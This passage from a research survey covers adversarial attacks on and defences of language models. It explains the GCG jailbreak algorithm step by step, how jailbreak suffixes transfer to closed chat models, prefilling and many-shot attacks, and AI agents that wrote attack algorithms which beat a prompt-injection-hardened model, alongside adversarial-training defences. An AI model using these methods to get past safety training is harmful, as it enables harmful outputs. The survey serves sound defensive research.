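| Character changes found without gradients | 8.60% | 95.6% |
| Shifted embeddings | 8.03% | 87.4% |
| HotFlip changes | 7.65% | 69.3% |

Training on shifted embeddings, a continuous attack, improved robustness to real character changes, a discrete attack, by only 11 points. Training on real character changes protected the classifier better and also gave the lowest error on unaltered text.

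The attack's 69% success rate is still high, and Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute it to a difference between the attacks used in training and testing. To save time in training, they computed the gradient once and changed 20% of the characters together, whereas the test attack recomputed the gradient after every change. The 2016 ImageNet network failed because of the same mismatch between one-step training and an iterative attack, but here the training still helped somewhat.

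*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) showed another way that training on real text can go wrong. Jia and Liang ended SQuAD paragraphs with an extra sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. The correct answer stayed the same, so the attack did not have to preserve the paragraph's meaning. Models often gave the false answer in the added sentence.

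When they retrained a model on such paragraphs, it resisted the attack well. But when they moved the distracting sentence from the end of the paragraph to the start and drew the false answers from a different list, the retrained model did almost as badly as the original. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the false answers it had seen before. As with label leaking on ImageNet, the model had learned patterns specific to one attack, and a developer who tested only with that attack would have missed the weakness.

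ALUM never trains the model on these distracting sentences, so the model cannot learn their position. BERT trained with ALUM scored 60.4 F1 on Jia and Liang's attacked paragraphs, compared with 56.2 for the version trained for the same time without it. This improvement is probably more general than Jia and Liang's, but the model still scores 30 points lower on the attacked paragraphs than on ordinary SQuAD.

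### When text attacks were too weak to tell

By 2023 researchers were attacking chat models, and the existing attacks often failed. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tried to make three models produce toxic words by changing up to 30 tokens of a conversation. They used ARCA, a token search that improves on HotFlip and universal triggers, and GBDA, which optimises a smooth version of the choice between tokens.

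| Model | ARCA, tokens after the question | ARCA, tokens before it | GBDA, tokens after the question | GBDA, tokens before it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 84% | 67% | 16% | 12% |
| LLaMA | 61% | 2% | 10% | 1% |
| Vicuna (fine-tuned to avoid harmful output) | 8% | 6% | 1% | 0% |

Vicuna looks fairly safe here, but LLaMA, which had no such fine-tuning, also looks safe when the altered tokens come before the question. Low success rates can therefore mean that the attack is weak.

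To find out, Carlini and colleagues built test cases in which brute-force search had already found a successful input, but the attacks still failed to find it. The retrained-last-layer test for image defences uses the same logic.

Carlini and colleagues also attacked chat models that accept pictures. Pixels are a continuous input, and ordinary gradient attacks on them easily made the models produce harmful text despite their safety training. They conjectured that better text attacks would achieve the same.

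### Greedy coordinate gradient

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, soon confirmed this with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). The attack adds a short string of tokens to a request and tries to make the model begin its reply by agreeing, because a model that starts this way usually continues. The loss is minus the log-probability of such a beginning, so the attacker wants to lower it. Each step works as follows:

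1. Compute the gradient once and use HotFlip's estimate to list promising replacements for every token in the string.
2. Draw a random sample from these lists. Each candidate string differs from the current one in a single token.
3. Run the model on every candidate and measure its actual loss.
4. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss and start again.

The attack uses the gradient only to find candidate token swaps, then chooses among them by computing the model's actual loss. This addresses the weakness of HotFlip's linear approximation, which can make a distant token look good when it is actually a poor replacement. AutoPrompt, an earlier method, works almost identically but considers replacements at only one position per step.

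Zou and colleagues compared the methods on two tasks. In the first, the model had to output a given harmful string word for word. In the second, they optimised one string on 25 harmful requests and tried it on 100 others.

| Attack | Vicuna, exact string | Llama 2, exact string | Vicuna, new requests | Llama 2, new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| PEZ (another gradient-based method) | 0% | 0% | 3% | 1% |
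| AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% | 98% | 35% |
| GCG | 88% | 57% | 98% | 84% |

Searching all token positions instead of one made the attack much more successful for the same number of model runs. On new requests to Vicuna, though, the older AutoPrompt did as well as GCG, so a tester who knew only GBDA and PEZ would have greatly overestimated the robustness of a model that AutoPrompt could break almost every time. The attack strings can also work on models the attacker has no access to.

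### What the search costs

GCG's string has 20 tokens in these experiments. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are 32,000²⁰ possible strings, or about 10⁹⁰. A standard run takes 500 steps and scores 512 candidates at each, for a total of 256,000. Roughly 640,000 strings differ from the current one in a single token, and each step scores fewer than one in a thousand of them.

Adversarial training on images typically uses about ten PGD steps per image, each of which changes every pixel, while a GCG step changes one token. If a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, ten PGD steps take as much compute as 30 forward passes, and a GCG run takes as much as 257,500, more than 8,000 times as many. Generating a new GCG attack for each of 10,000 training prompts would require scoring 2.56 billion candidates for a single pass through the data.

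## When does an attack made on one model work on another?

GCG needs the gradients of the model it attacks, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the parameters of their chat models private. An attacker can still run GCG on an open model and try the resulting string on a closed one. People who attacked image classifiers faced the same obstacle first, and most explanations of why attacks transfer come from their work.

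### Transfer between image classifiers

In 2016 Papernot and colleagues attacked image classifiers that companies ran as online services. They built their attacks on surrogate models trained on the services' answers, much as Biggio and colleagues had done with malicious PDF files. Later that year Yanpei Liu and colleagues found that examples built to make one network give a chosen wrong label rarely made another network give that label. The examples succeeded far more often when the attacker built them on several networks at once.

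Some iterative attacks transfer better than FGSM, although the ones Kurakin and colleagues tried transferred worse. Dong and colleagues' momentum attack transferred better because it follows a running sum of gradients, in which the quirks of one network's loss at single points partly cancel. Other attackers use input diversity, which means randomly resizing the picture before each gradient computation so that the change has to work on many versions of it.

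One early explanation of why attacks transfer was that separately trained models end up with similar weights. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024), this may be true for simpler data such as MNIST, but it isn't for ImageNet. Yanpei Liu and colleagues instead attributed transfer to similar boundaries between classes, which can occur even in networks with different structures, according to *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-transferability* (2020).

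Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how much two models' vulnerabilities overlap in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. In adversarial directions, the models' decision boundaries lay at similar distances from the data. For two simple MNIST networks, the examples that transferred spanned 25 of the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image.

A short calculation shows what determines the number of such directions. Suppose the loss is roughly linear around a picture, with gradient g, and a step of length ε fools the model if it raises the loss by at least γ. Let r₁ to r_k be perpendicular directions of length 1 that all succeed, so that ε(g·rᵢ) ≥ γ for each. The squares of the products g·rᵢ cannot add up to more than ‖g‖², which gives

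$$k\;\le\;\left(\frac{\epsilon\,\|g\|}{\gamma}\right)^2 .$$

The fraction compares how much a step straight along the gradient raises the loss with how much the attacker needs to raise it. If that step raises the loss three times as much as necessary, up to nine perpendicular directions work, but if it raises the loss just enough, only one does. The more such directions two models have, the more likely they are to share some. This may be why the 2016 attacks transferred so much better at ε = 16 than at ε = 8, since doubling ε quadruples the maximum number of directions.

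*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* also discusses the hypothesis that if two models are both accurate and vulnerable to adversarial examples, examples made on one will fool the other. If this were true, no defence could stop transferred attacks without also stopping white-box attacks. The results on chat models below are evidence against the hypothesis.

### Features that models share

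Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that attacks transfer because of "non-robust features" in the data. These are patterns in a picture that help predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse. Two networks trained on separate samples of the same kind of data tend to learn the same patterns, so reversing one of these patterns misleads both networks.

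To show that such features exist, they altered each training picture until a network classified it as something else, then relabelled it as that class. A dog picture altered this way still looks like a dog to a person, but its label is now "cat". They trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on ordinary ones.

In one version of the experiment, the researchers chose each picture's wrong label at random, so the visible object gave no clue to the label. In the other, they gave every picture of a class the same wrong label. If every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a network that learns to recognise the visible dog will call ordinary dogs cats. Both networks still classified ordinary pictures far better than chance, which they could only have learned to do from the small changes to the training pictures.

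Ilyas and colleagues then trained five architectures on relabelled pictures made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned the most from these pictures. This fits the theory, but five architectures is a small sample, and a network built like a ResNet-50 might score highly on both measures for other reasons.

Some adversarial examples do not fit the theory. In a reply from the same year, Preetum Nakkiran constructed examples that fooled one network but did not transfer to others, and a network trained on them learned nothing useful about ordinary pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that do not rely on non-robust features and seem to be specific to one network's weights. An attack that follows one network's loss closely for many steps can exploit these bugs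 as well as features that other networks share, which would explain why early iterative attacks transferred poorly.

### From open chat models to closed ones

Zou and colleagues used GCG to optimise one string on 25 harmful requests and two open models, Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B. Researchers call such a string a suffix because it follows the request. They made two suffixes this way and a third that also used two Guanaco models, and tried them on 388 other requests to closed models. The success rates were:

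| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| At least one of these suffixes works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

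The often-quoted attack success rates of 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4 come from the paper's text and are slightly higher than those in its results table. Both pairs of figures are for an attacker who may try several suffixes on each request, whereas a single short suffix worked on GPT-3.5 between a third and half of the time. The PaLM 2 figures are also generous because a request counted as a success if any of eight sampled replies complied.

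*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) ran the same attack with the same surrogates and tested the resulting suffixes on 13 open models. The suffixes transferred somewhat to MPT-7B and Guanaco-7B, but on average they did not increase harmful replies from Starling-7B-beta or the chat versions of Gemma-7B and Llama-2-7B.

### Why the two studies disagree

The choice of target model matters most. In Zou and colleagues' results, the success rate for the same set of suffixes ranges from 2.1% on Claude 2 to 86.6% on GPT-3.5. They suggest that GPT-3.5 was unusually easy to attack because Vicuna, which they used to make the suffixes, was trained on ChatGPT's replies, and attacks on image classifiers transfer especially well between a model and one trained to imitate it. Their results support this only in part, because the better Vicuna suffix worked as often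 on GPT-4 as on GPT-3.5, and the large gap between the two appears only when the third suffix is included.

The type of safety training explains much of the rest. The three model families that resisted in Meade and colleagues' tests had all gone through preference training, in which people or another model compare replies and the model learns to give the preferred kind more often. Most of the other models had only learned to imitate good replies. To compare the two approaches more directly, the researchers fine-tuned the base version of Llama-2-7B on replies from the preference-trained chat version. The resulting copy seemed about as safe as the chat version, giving harmful replies to 0.2% of requests across five benchmarks, compared with 0.0%. But GCG broke the copy within a few steps, while the chat version was much harder to break.

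GPT-3.5 had preference training but was still vulnerable to transferred suffixes, so this training does not guarantee resistance. It is not always necessary either, because OpenChat-3.5 resisted some transferred suffixes without it.

The scoring method probably explains less of the difference. Zou and colleagues' automatic test counted a reply as harmful if it contained no typical refusal phrase from a list, so a confused or irrelevant reply could pass. Meade and colleagues used Llama Guard, a model that judges whether a reply is harmful. When they switched to the phrase test, they reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but still saw little transfer to GPT-4. They also averaged over three suffixes, while Zou and colleagues' highest figures count a request as a success if any suffix works. On GPT-3.5, counting success with any of several suffixes, rather than with one short suffix, raises the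 success rate by 39 to 52 percentage points, which alone can turn a moderate result into a near-total one.

Meade and colleagues also built suffixes on the preference-trained models, and these did not transfer either. This is weaker evidence against transfer than it seems, because many of the suffixes hardly worked even on the model they were made for. On Llama-2-13B, they increased harmful replies by an average of 4 percentage points, equivalent to one of the 25 requests tested.

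The failure of Vicuna's suffixes on Llama 2 is more informative, because those suffixes did work on Vicuna. When Zou and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B directly, they succeeded on 84% of new requests. A model can therefore be vulnerable to a white-box attack and still resist attacks transferred from other vulnerable models, which contradicts the pessimistic hypothesis from 2017.

### What predicts that a suffix will transfer?

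Running the search for longer does not reliably improve transfer. Zou and colleagues found that success against closed models rose during the first half of a run and then began to fall, even though the loss on the surrogates kept decreasing slowly. The suffix had apparently begun to overfit the surrogates. Kurakin and colleagues suspected the same of their iterative attacks on images.

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) looked for predictors of transfer inside the model. They relied on earlier work showing that chat models have a refusal direction, which is the average of the model's internal activations over harmful requests minus the average over harmless ones. Adding this direction to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model less likely to refuse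 harmful ones.

Write v for the refusal direction, a for the activations on a request alone, and a′ for the activations once the suffix follows it. The suffix push is

$$\Delta=a\cdot v-a'\cdot v .$$

A suffix's push is the amount by which it lowers a request's score along the refusal direction, so a suffix that lowers the score from 8 to 3 has a push of 5. The team generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four open models and tested each suffix on the 99 requests it had not been made for, which gave 990,000 pairs per model. A one-standard-deviation increase in push multiplied the odds of success by 3.6 to 35, depending on the model. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one had a much smaller effect, at most doubling the odds.

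Most of this concerns transfer between requests within one model. The team studied transfer between models only for Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. Suffixes from Llama, which is harder to break, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's suffixes did on Llama. The push again predicted success from Llama to Qwen, but too few suffixes transferred from Qwen to Llama to analyse.

The push also nearly restates that an attack succeeded, since a model that refuses harmful requests must in some way stop treating a request as harmful before it answers. Measuring the push requires access to the target's activations, which a black-box attacker lacks. However, one experiment gives some evidence that the push contributes to success. When Ball and colleagues rewarded GCG for a larger push, the share of successful pairs on Llama 3.2 rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting. A stronger reward reduced the share to about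 1%.

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) examines why some suffixes work on many requests to the same model. A chat system inserts a few formatting tokens between the user's message and the model's reply. When the researchers blocked the flow of information from the suffix to these tokens in Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the jailbreaks failed. The strongest suffixes supplied most of the information that reached the last of these tokens, while the harmful request supplied very little. Suppressing this effect at least halved the attack's success and barely affected the model's usefulness. The researchers did not test whether the same suffixes work on other models.

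### Two networks that compute the same function

All the attacks so far change pixels or text, which every model receives in the same form. A continuous attack on a language model instead changes its embeddings or activations. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) argues that such attacks should not normally transfer, even between models that behave identically.

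Their proof uses a network that first converts an input x into a representation φ(x), a list of H numbers, and then multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

$$f(x)=w\cdot\varphi(x).$$

A second network uses the same representation, rotated by a matrix Q, and adjusts its weights to match:

$$\tilde f(x)=(Q^{\top}w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\varphi(x))=w\cdot\varphi(x)=f(x).$$

The two networks give the same output for every input, including altered ones, so any attack on the input has exactly the same effect on both.

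Suppose the attacker adds the same δ to both networks' representations. The first network's output changes by w·δ and the second's by w·(Qδ), which are generally different. For example, let the first network have the representation (3, 1) and the weights (1, 0), so that its output is 3, and let the answer depend on whether the output is positive. Adding (−4, 0) makes the output −1 and changes the answer. A second network with the representation and weights both rotated by 90 degrees has the representation (1, −3) and the weights (0, −1), and its output is also 3. Adding (−4, 0) to this representation gives (−3, −3), but the output is still 3, so the answer doesn't change.

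Under an L2 limit, the strongest attack on the first network points along w. The fraction of its effect that carries over to the second network is

$$R=\frac{w\cdot(Qw)}{\|w\|^2}=\cos\theta,$$

where θ is the angle between w and its rotated version. If the rotation is random, R behaves like one coordinate of a random arrow of length 1 in H dimensions. The squares of the H coordinates add up to 1, so the average of R² is 1/H. The average of R itself is zero, because the attack is as likely to push the second network's output the wrong way as the right way. Ignoring the sign, the average size is about

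$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}} .$$

Many language models with seven or eight billion parameters have H = 4,096, which gives 1.2%. The chance that at least a tenth of the effect carries over, in either direction, is below three in a billion.

The average harm falls with the square root of the number of dimensions, H, so quadrupling H halves it. Gupta and colleagues describe the harm as falling exponentially with H, which is true of the chance of any given large effect but not of the average size. They acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a random rotation, which is why the argument needs experiments.

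### Testing the argument on classifiers and language models

The first test used ten ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting point. Each attack was a single change meant to make one network, the source, assign a chosen wrong label to 20 pictures from the same class. Changes to the pixels worked on other networks about as often as on the source, or slightly less often. When the change was made to an internal layer instead, it worked on the source but rarely on the others. Of the internal layers, the first gave the best transfer, perhaps because the networks' representations have not yet diverged much there.

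Researchers tested soft prompts on language models. These are lists of embeddings that an attacker optimises freely and places before the request. A soft prompt fits only models whose embeddings have the same length, so the researchers compared eight models in three groups. Soft prompts that broke one model mostly had no effect on the others in its group. However, the attack's success on the source model varied a lot between runs.

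The theory also predicts an exception, which is that an attack should transfer between models whose representations line up. To test this, the team fine-tuned one Llama 3 model on three different datasets and saved copies during training, which gave 13 closely related models. Soft prompts transferred well between them. The cosine similarity between two of these models' representations of the same text was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for models that different companies had trained separately.

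A second measure, centred kernel alignment, compares the overall arrangement of the representations and ignores rotations. Some pairs of independently trained models scored as high as 0.99. We would expect a high score on this measure and a cosine similarity near zero if one model's representation were roughly a rotated copy of the other's, so the simple proof may be less artificial than it looks.

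### Jailbreak images

Two teams independently reported in 2024 that images optimised to jailbreak one vision-language model did not work on others. Schaeffer and colleagues failed to make an image transfer even when they optimised it on eight models at once. This was surprising, since adversarial images transfer between classifiers and GCG suffixes transfer between some chat models.

Gupta and colleagues first checked that text attacks transfer between vision-language models. They ran GCG on two models at a time and tested the suffixes on 14 others. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100% and tended to be higher when the target used the same underlying language model as the source.

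In their explanation of the image results, a picture acts on the language model like a change to its internal representation. Each system learns its own adapter, the small network that connects the vision encoder to the language model. No two of the systems they compared had similar representations of the same pictures after the adapter. When they skipped the encoder and adapter and optimised the embeddings directly on the language model, the attack did transfer to other systems.

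The measurements make the adapter a plausible cause of the failed transfers, but the proof does not cover this case. Pixels are an input to the whole system, so if two vision-language models computed the same function, a jailbreak image would transfer perfectly however much their adapters differed. Since the images fail to transfer, the systems must respond differently to them, whereas the theory assumes that they respond alike. Rando and colleagues, the second team, also saw poor transfer between models that process images and text together from the start and have no separate adapter.

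The failures to transfer involve a demanding kind of attack, an image that makes a model obey any harmful request. Gupta and colleagues list other studies in which adversarial images did transfer. Those attacks used changes with a visible meaning, targeted one particular output, or were only meant to make the model's text generally toxic.

### Evidence from 2026

Attacks can also transfer from one version of a model to the next. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which refused all their direct harmful requests. But a jailbreak published for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked on it unchanged, with a 100% success rate.

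A person wrote this jailbreak, so it need not depend on the details of one model's loss, as a GCG suffix may. The two models' shared origin may have helped it transfer, but the test had no control to show this, and Struppek and colleagues did not try the jailbreak on other companies' models. Two other simple attacks succeeded on V4-Pro 99.6% of the time, so the model may simply be easy to attack.

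In *Claudini* (2026), attack algorithms, rather than attack strings, transferred between models. The researchers gave AI agents, including Claude Opus 4.6, a library of more than 30 existing attacks and had them write better ones. The agents developed their attacks on three small open models, trying to make them output random tokens, with no harmful content involved. On new random targets, their algorithms beat all the existing attacks across five models, two of which the agents had not used.

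The researchers then ran the best algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a much larger model that its developers had adversarially trained to ignore instructions hidden in documents and other untrusted text. The algorithms made the model follow the hidden instruction in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best existing method after automatic tuning. The agents had built the new algorithms mostly by recombining and tuning parts of published attacks.

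Each of these attacks used the 70B model's own gradients to find new strings, so the result doesn't show whether a string made on a small model would work on a large one. It does mean that an attacker with white-box access can develop a method on small models, using less compute, and then use it on a large model that its developers have hardened.

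## How are chat models trained against attacks, and what do the methods achieve?

Adversarial training on images makes the one correct label for each picture more likely. But a chat model can comply with a harmful request in many different wordings, so making one refusal more likely still leaves many harmful replies possible. A model that refused every request would withstand every attack, but it would be useless.

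Most methods therefore combine three loss terms. Write x′ for a harmful request after an attack has altered it, r for a refusal, h for a harmful answer, and a for a good answer to an ordinary request u:

$$\text{Loss}=\underbrace{-\log p(r\mid x')}_{\text{toward}}\;+\;\underbrace{\log p(h\mid x')}_{\text{away}}\;\underbrace{-\,\log p(a\mid u)}_{\text{utility}}$$

The toward term makes the model more likely to refuse, the away term makes it less likely to give the harmful answer, and the utility term keeps it answering ordinary requests.

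The attack picks x′ to make the harmful answer as likely as possible, while the away term trains the model to make that answer less likely. Only this term is therefore a min-max problem like the one for images. A different x′ might lower the probability of a refusal further, but Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, leave that attack to future work.

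The away term also needs a limit. Cutting the harmful answer's probability from 1% to 0.01% lowers log p as much as cutting it from 100% to 1%, so training can keep reducing an already tiny probability and damage the model. Xhonneux and colleagues clamp the term once it falls below a threshold.

### Attacks written by people

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, trained a classifier rather than a chat model. A language model wrote the next sentence of a story, and the classifier was meant to reject the sentence if a character got hurt. Contractors wrote sentences describing injuries that the classifier failed to detect, and GPT-3 paraphrased them. The contractors then wrote more using a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements. Over three rounds, the team added about 19,000 such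 examples to the training data.

Contractors using the tool needed 13 minutes on average to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 to 44 minutes. An attacker with the tool could still find about two failures an hour, although these tended to describe less obvious injuries. An ordinary test set would not have shown the improvement, because the original and final classifiers each let through 2 of 2,447 injurious sentences. Both rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. A story generator can replace a rejected sentence, but a chat model that refused a quarter of harmless requests would annoy its users.

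Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, considered training a chat model on GCG, the token-swapping attack, but a single attack string could take hours to build. Instead, they trained LLaMA-7B to refuse human-written harmful requests in one out of every five fine-tuning steps. Optimised attack strings succeeded 96% of the time with or without this training. When they applied it to a model that had already learned to follow instructions, the rate was still 95%. The requests were not built against the model being trained, so this is weak evidence about adversarial training proper.

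They also tried a training step that pushed the model away from harmful answers. The model then repeated a single token in reply to almost every request, even when only one step in twenty used harmful data.

### R2D2 and its pool of attack strings

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, made GCG training affordable by reusing attacks. Their method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), keeps a pool of 180 attack strings, each paired with the harmful reply it should produce. Each training step has three parts:

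1. Draw 8 strings from the pool.
2. Improve each string with 5 GCG steps against the current model.
3. Update the model using the toward, away and utility losses.

After every 50 updates, R2D2 resets a fifth of the pool to keep the strings varied. Training took 500 updates and 16 hours on eight A100 GPUs, or 128 GPU-hours. A fresh GCG attack takes about 20 minutes on one such GPU, so running one for each of the 4,000 draws would have taken about 1,330 GPU-hours. R2D2 needs less compute partly because its attacks are weaker. A string stays in the pool for about 250 updates on average and receives roughly 55 GCG steps in that time, compared with 500 in a standard attack.

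Mazeika and colleagues started from Mistral 7B and compared the result with Zephyr 7B, a chat model built from the same base. Attack success rates were:

| Attack | How it works | Zephyr | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | gradient-guided token swaps | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| AutoPrompt | an older gradient-guided search | 60.5% | 5.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | prompts written by people | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| AutoDAN | a genetic algorithm over readable prompts | 75.0% | 17.0% |
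| PAIR | another model keeps rewriting the request | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP | another model explores a tree of rewrites | 66.5% | 60.8% |

Robustness carried over well to AutoPrompt and, less completely, to human jailbreaks and AutoDAN. It hardly carried over to PAIR and TAP, and Mazeika and colleagues suggest training on several kinds of attack. Robustness also varied by type of request, which the averages don't show. GCG never succeeded on plain requests, but it succeeded on 21% of requests that came with a passage of context. R2D2 complied with 48% of the requests with context even without an attack.

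### Attacks inside the model

Continuous attacks avoid GCG's slow search over tokens, but training on them is useful only if the robustness carries over to real text.

Latent adversarial training perturbs a hidden layer, as SMAAT does, but Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) aimed to remove failures that the developer doesn't know about. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, they argue that the method can defend against such failures. Nobody may think to test the input that triggers a rare harmful behaviour, but a small change to the activations may trigger the behaviour directly.

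Researchers fine-tuned an ImageNet ResNet-50 and tested it on 18 attacks from Kaufmann and colleagues' benchmark. Latent training gave the best trade-offs between ordinary and robust accuracy, while most versions trained on pixel attacks became less robust to these 18 attacks than before. The benefit of latent training was much smaller on text. On Ziegler and colleagues' injury task, it improved the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness to human-written attacks by only 1.1% more than training on shifted embeddings did. Some settings of both methods made a chat model respond more strongly to a hidden trigger that the researchers had planted.

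Casper and colleagues' attack made the desired output less likely. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, made it search for activations that produce a particular harmful answer. The attack shifts four layers at once, at the positions of the request's tokens, with a separate L2 limit for each layer. They compared three versions of Llama-3-8B:

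| Test | Original | Refusal training, no attacks | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's reply. In a many-shot attack, the attacker fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

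Most of the protection against GCG came from refusal training with toward and away terms but no attacks. Training on the continuous attacks mattered more against PAIR, which succeeded more often after refusal training alone than before it. The team added embedding and latent attacks together on this model, so the results don't show how much each contributed. They could still jailbreak the model by hand. The reported attack success rates may be too high, because in some cases most of the replies that the automatic judge marked as harmful may have been false alarms.

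### Shifting only the embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues perturb only the embeddings, using ten gradient steps. For Zephyr, each token's embedding can move by at most 7.5% of the average embedding's length. Their first method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), uses the three loss terms above. Their second, CAPO, needs no utility data. It compares the new model with the original through

$$m=\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(r\mid x')}{p_{\text{old}}(r\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(h\mid x')}{p_{\text{old}}(h\mid x)}$$

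and minimises (m − 1/(2β))². With β = 0.25, the target for m is 2, which means that the odds of the refusal over the harmful answer should be e², or about 7.4, times what they were in the original model without an attack. Going beyond that increases the loss, so the model has no reason to keep moving towards refusing everything.

They tested the models on attacks made of real text:

| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
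|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Original | 25% | 12.5% | 40% |
| | CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% |
| | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-2B | Original | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% |
| | CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% |
| | CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 87.5% | 65% | 90% |
| | CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 75% | 60% | 87.5% |
| | CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% |

Robustness to shifted embeddings carried over to text attacks, consistently for GCG and AutoDAN but unevenly for PAIR. Each figure comes from 40 requests, so a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

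The attacks were essential in this case. Training Gemma with CAPO but no attacks lowered GCG's success rate by only 2.5 percentage points, compared with 52.5 points for the standard version, which uses ten attack steps. A version with one attack step lowered it by 62.5 points. One-step training had given the 2016 ImageNet network almost no resistance to iterative attacks, but here it protected against GCG, which takes hundreds of steps. However, Xhonneux and colleagues tested the one-step model only with GCG, and catastrophic overfitting would be more likely to show up under a multi-step attack on the embeddings.

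Continuous training takes much less computation, though estimates of the difference vary. Xhonneux and colleagues count 166 million forward and backward passes for R2D2, 553,000 for CAPO and 234,000 for CAT. They assume that R2D2 ran for 2,000 updates with 32 attack strings each, whereas *HarmBench* reports 500 updates with 8 strings, which would take about a sixteenth of the computation. Pass counts also don't account for GPUs' ability to process many of GCG's candidates in parallel. Sheshadri and colleagues' method used about 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours.

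### Why embedding training might protect against text

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) studies this question in a linear transformer, a simplified network that can be analysed exactly. The model receives a prompt with N examples, each an input with its correct output, followed by a new input, and must predict the new input's output. It first multiplies every input by an embedding matrix W. During training, the attacker may shift the embedding of each example by up to ε. At test time, the attacker instead changes the last M inputs themselves by up to ρ each. This models adding a suffix to a prompt.

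The one-dimensional case shows the mechanism. If W is a single number w, the inputs have a variance of 1 and there are many examples, the trained model's prediction is roughly the correct answer multiplied by

$$\frac{w^2}{w^2+\epsilon^2}.$$

With w = 1 and ε = 1, this factor is one half. Training on shifted embeddings therefore makes the model respond less strongly to its prompt. This halves the effect of the attacker's changes to the examples, but it also makes the model's predictions on unaltered prompts half as large as they should be.

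For the general case, Fu and Wang prove that the error under attack is at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+O(1),$$

where the σᵢ are the singular values of W, which measure how much it stretches different directions. A larger training budget ε lowers the first term.

This makes carry-over plausible but doesn't establish it for chat models. The second term does not shrink, and a lower upper bound doesn't prove that the error itself is lower. The theoretical attacker changes numbers by limited amounts, whereas a real one swaps whole tokens. The protection also depends on the scale of the embeddings. If w grows to 10 while ε stays at 1, the factor rises to 0.99 and the protection almost disappears. Miyato and colleagues normalised their embeddings to prevent the same problem.

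The bound suggests avoiding very large and very small singular values, so Fu and Wang's method, ER-CAT, penalizes the variance of the singular values. On Llama-2-7B, PAIR's success rate was 4.6% with ER-CAT, compared with 13.4% with CAT, and usefulness hardly changed. On Llama-3.1-8B, usefulness was well below CAT's, and the robustness results were mixed.

ER-CAT also gives the adversarial loss a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for CAT. The lower weight alone could explain why some models stayed more useful, especially since varying the strength of the new penalty fivefold had no clear effect.

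### Rewriting the request first

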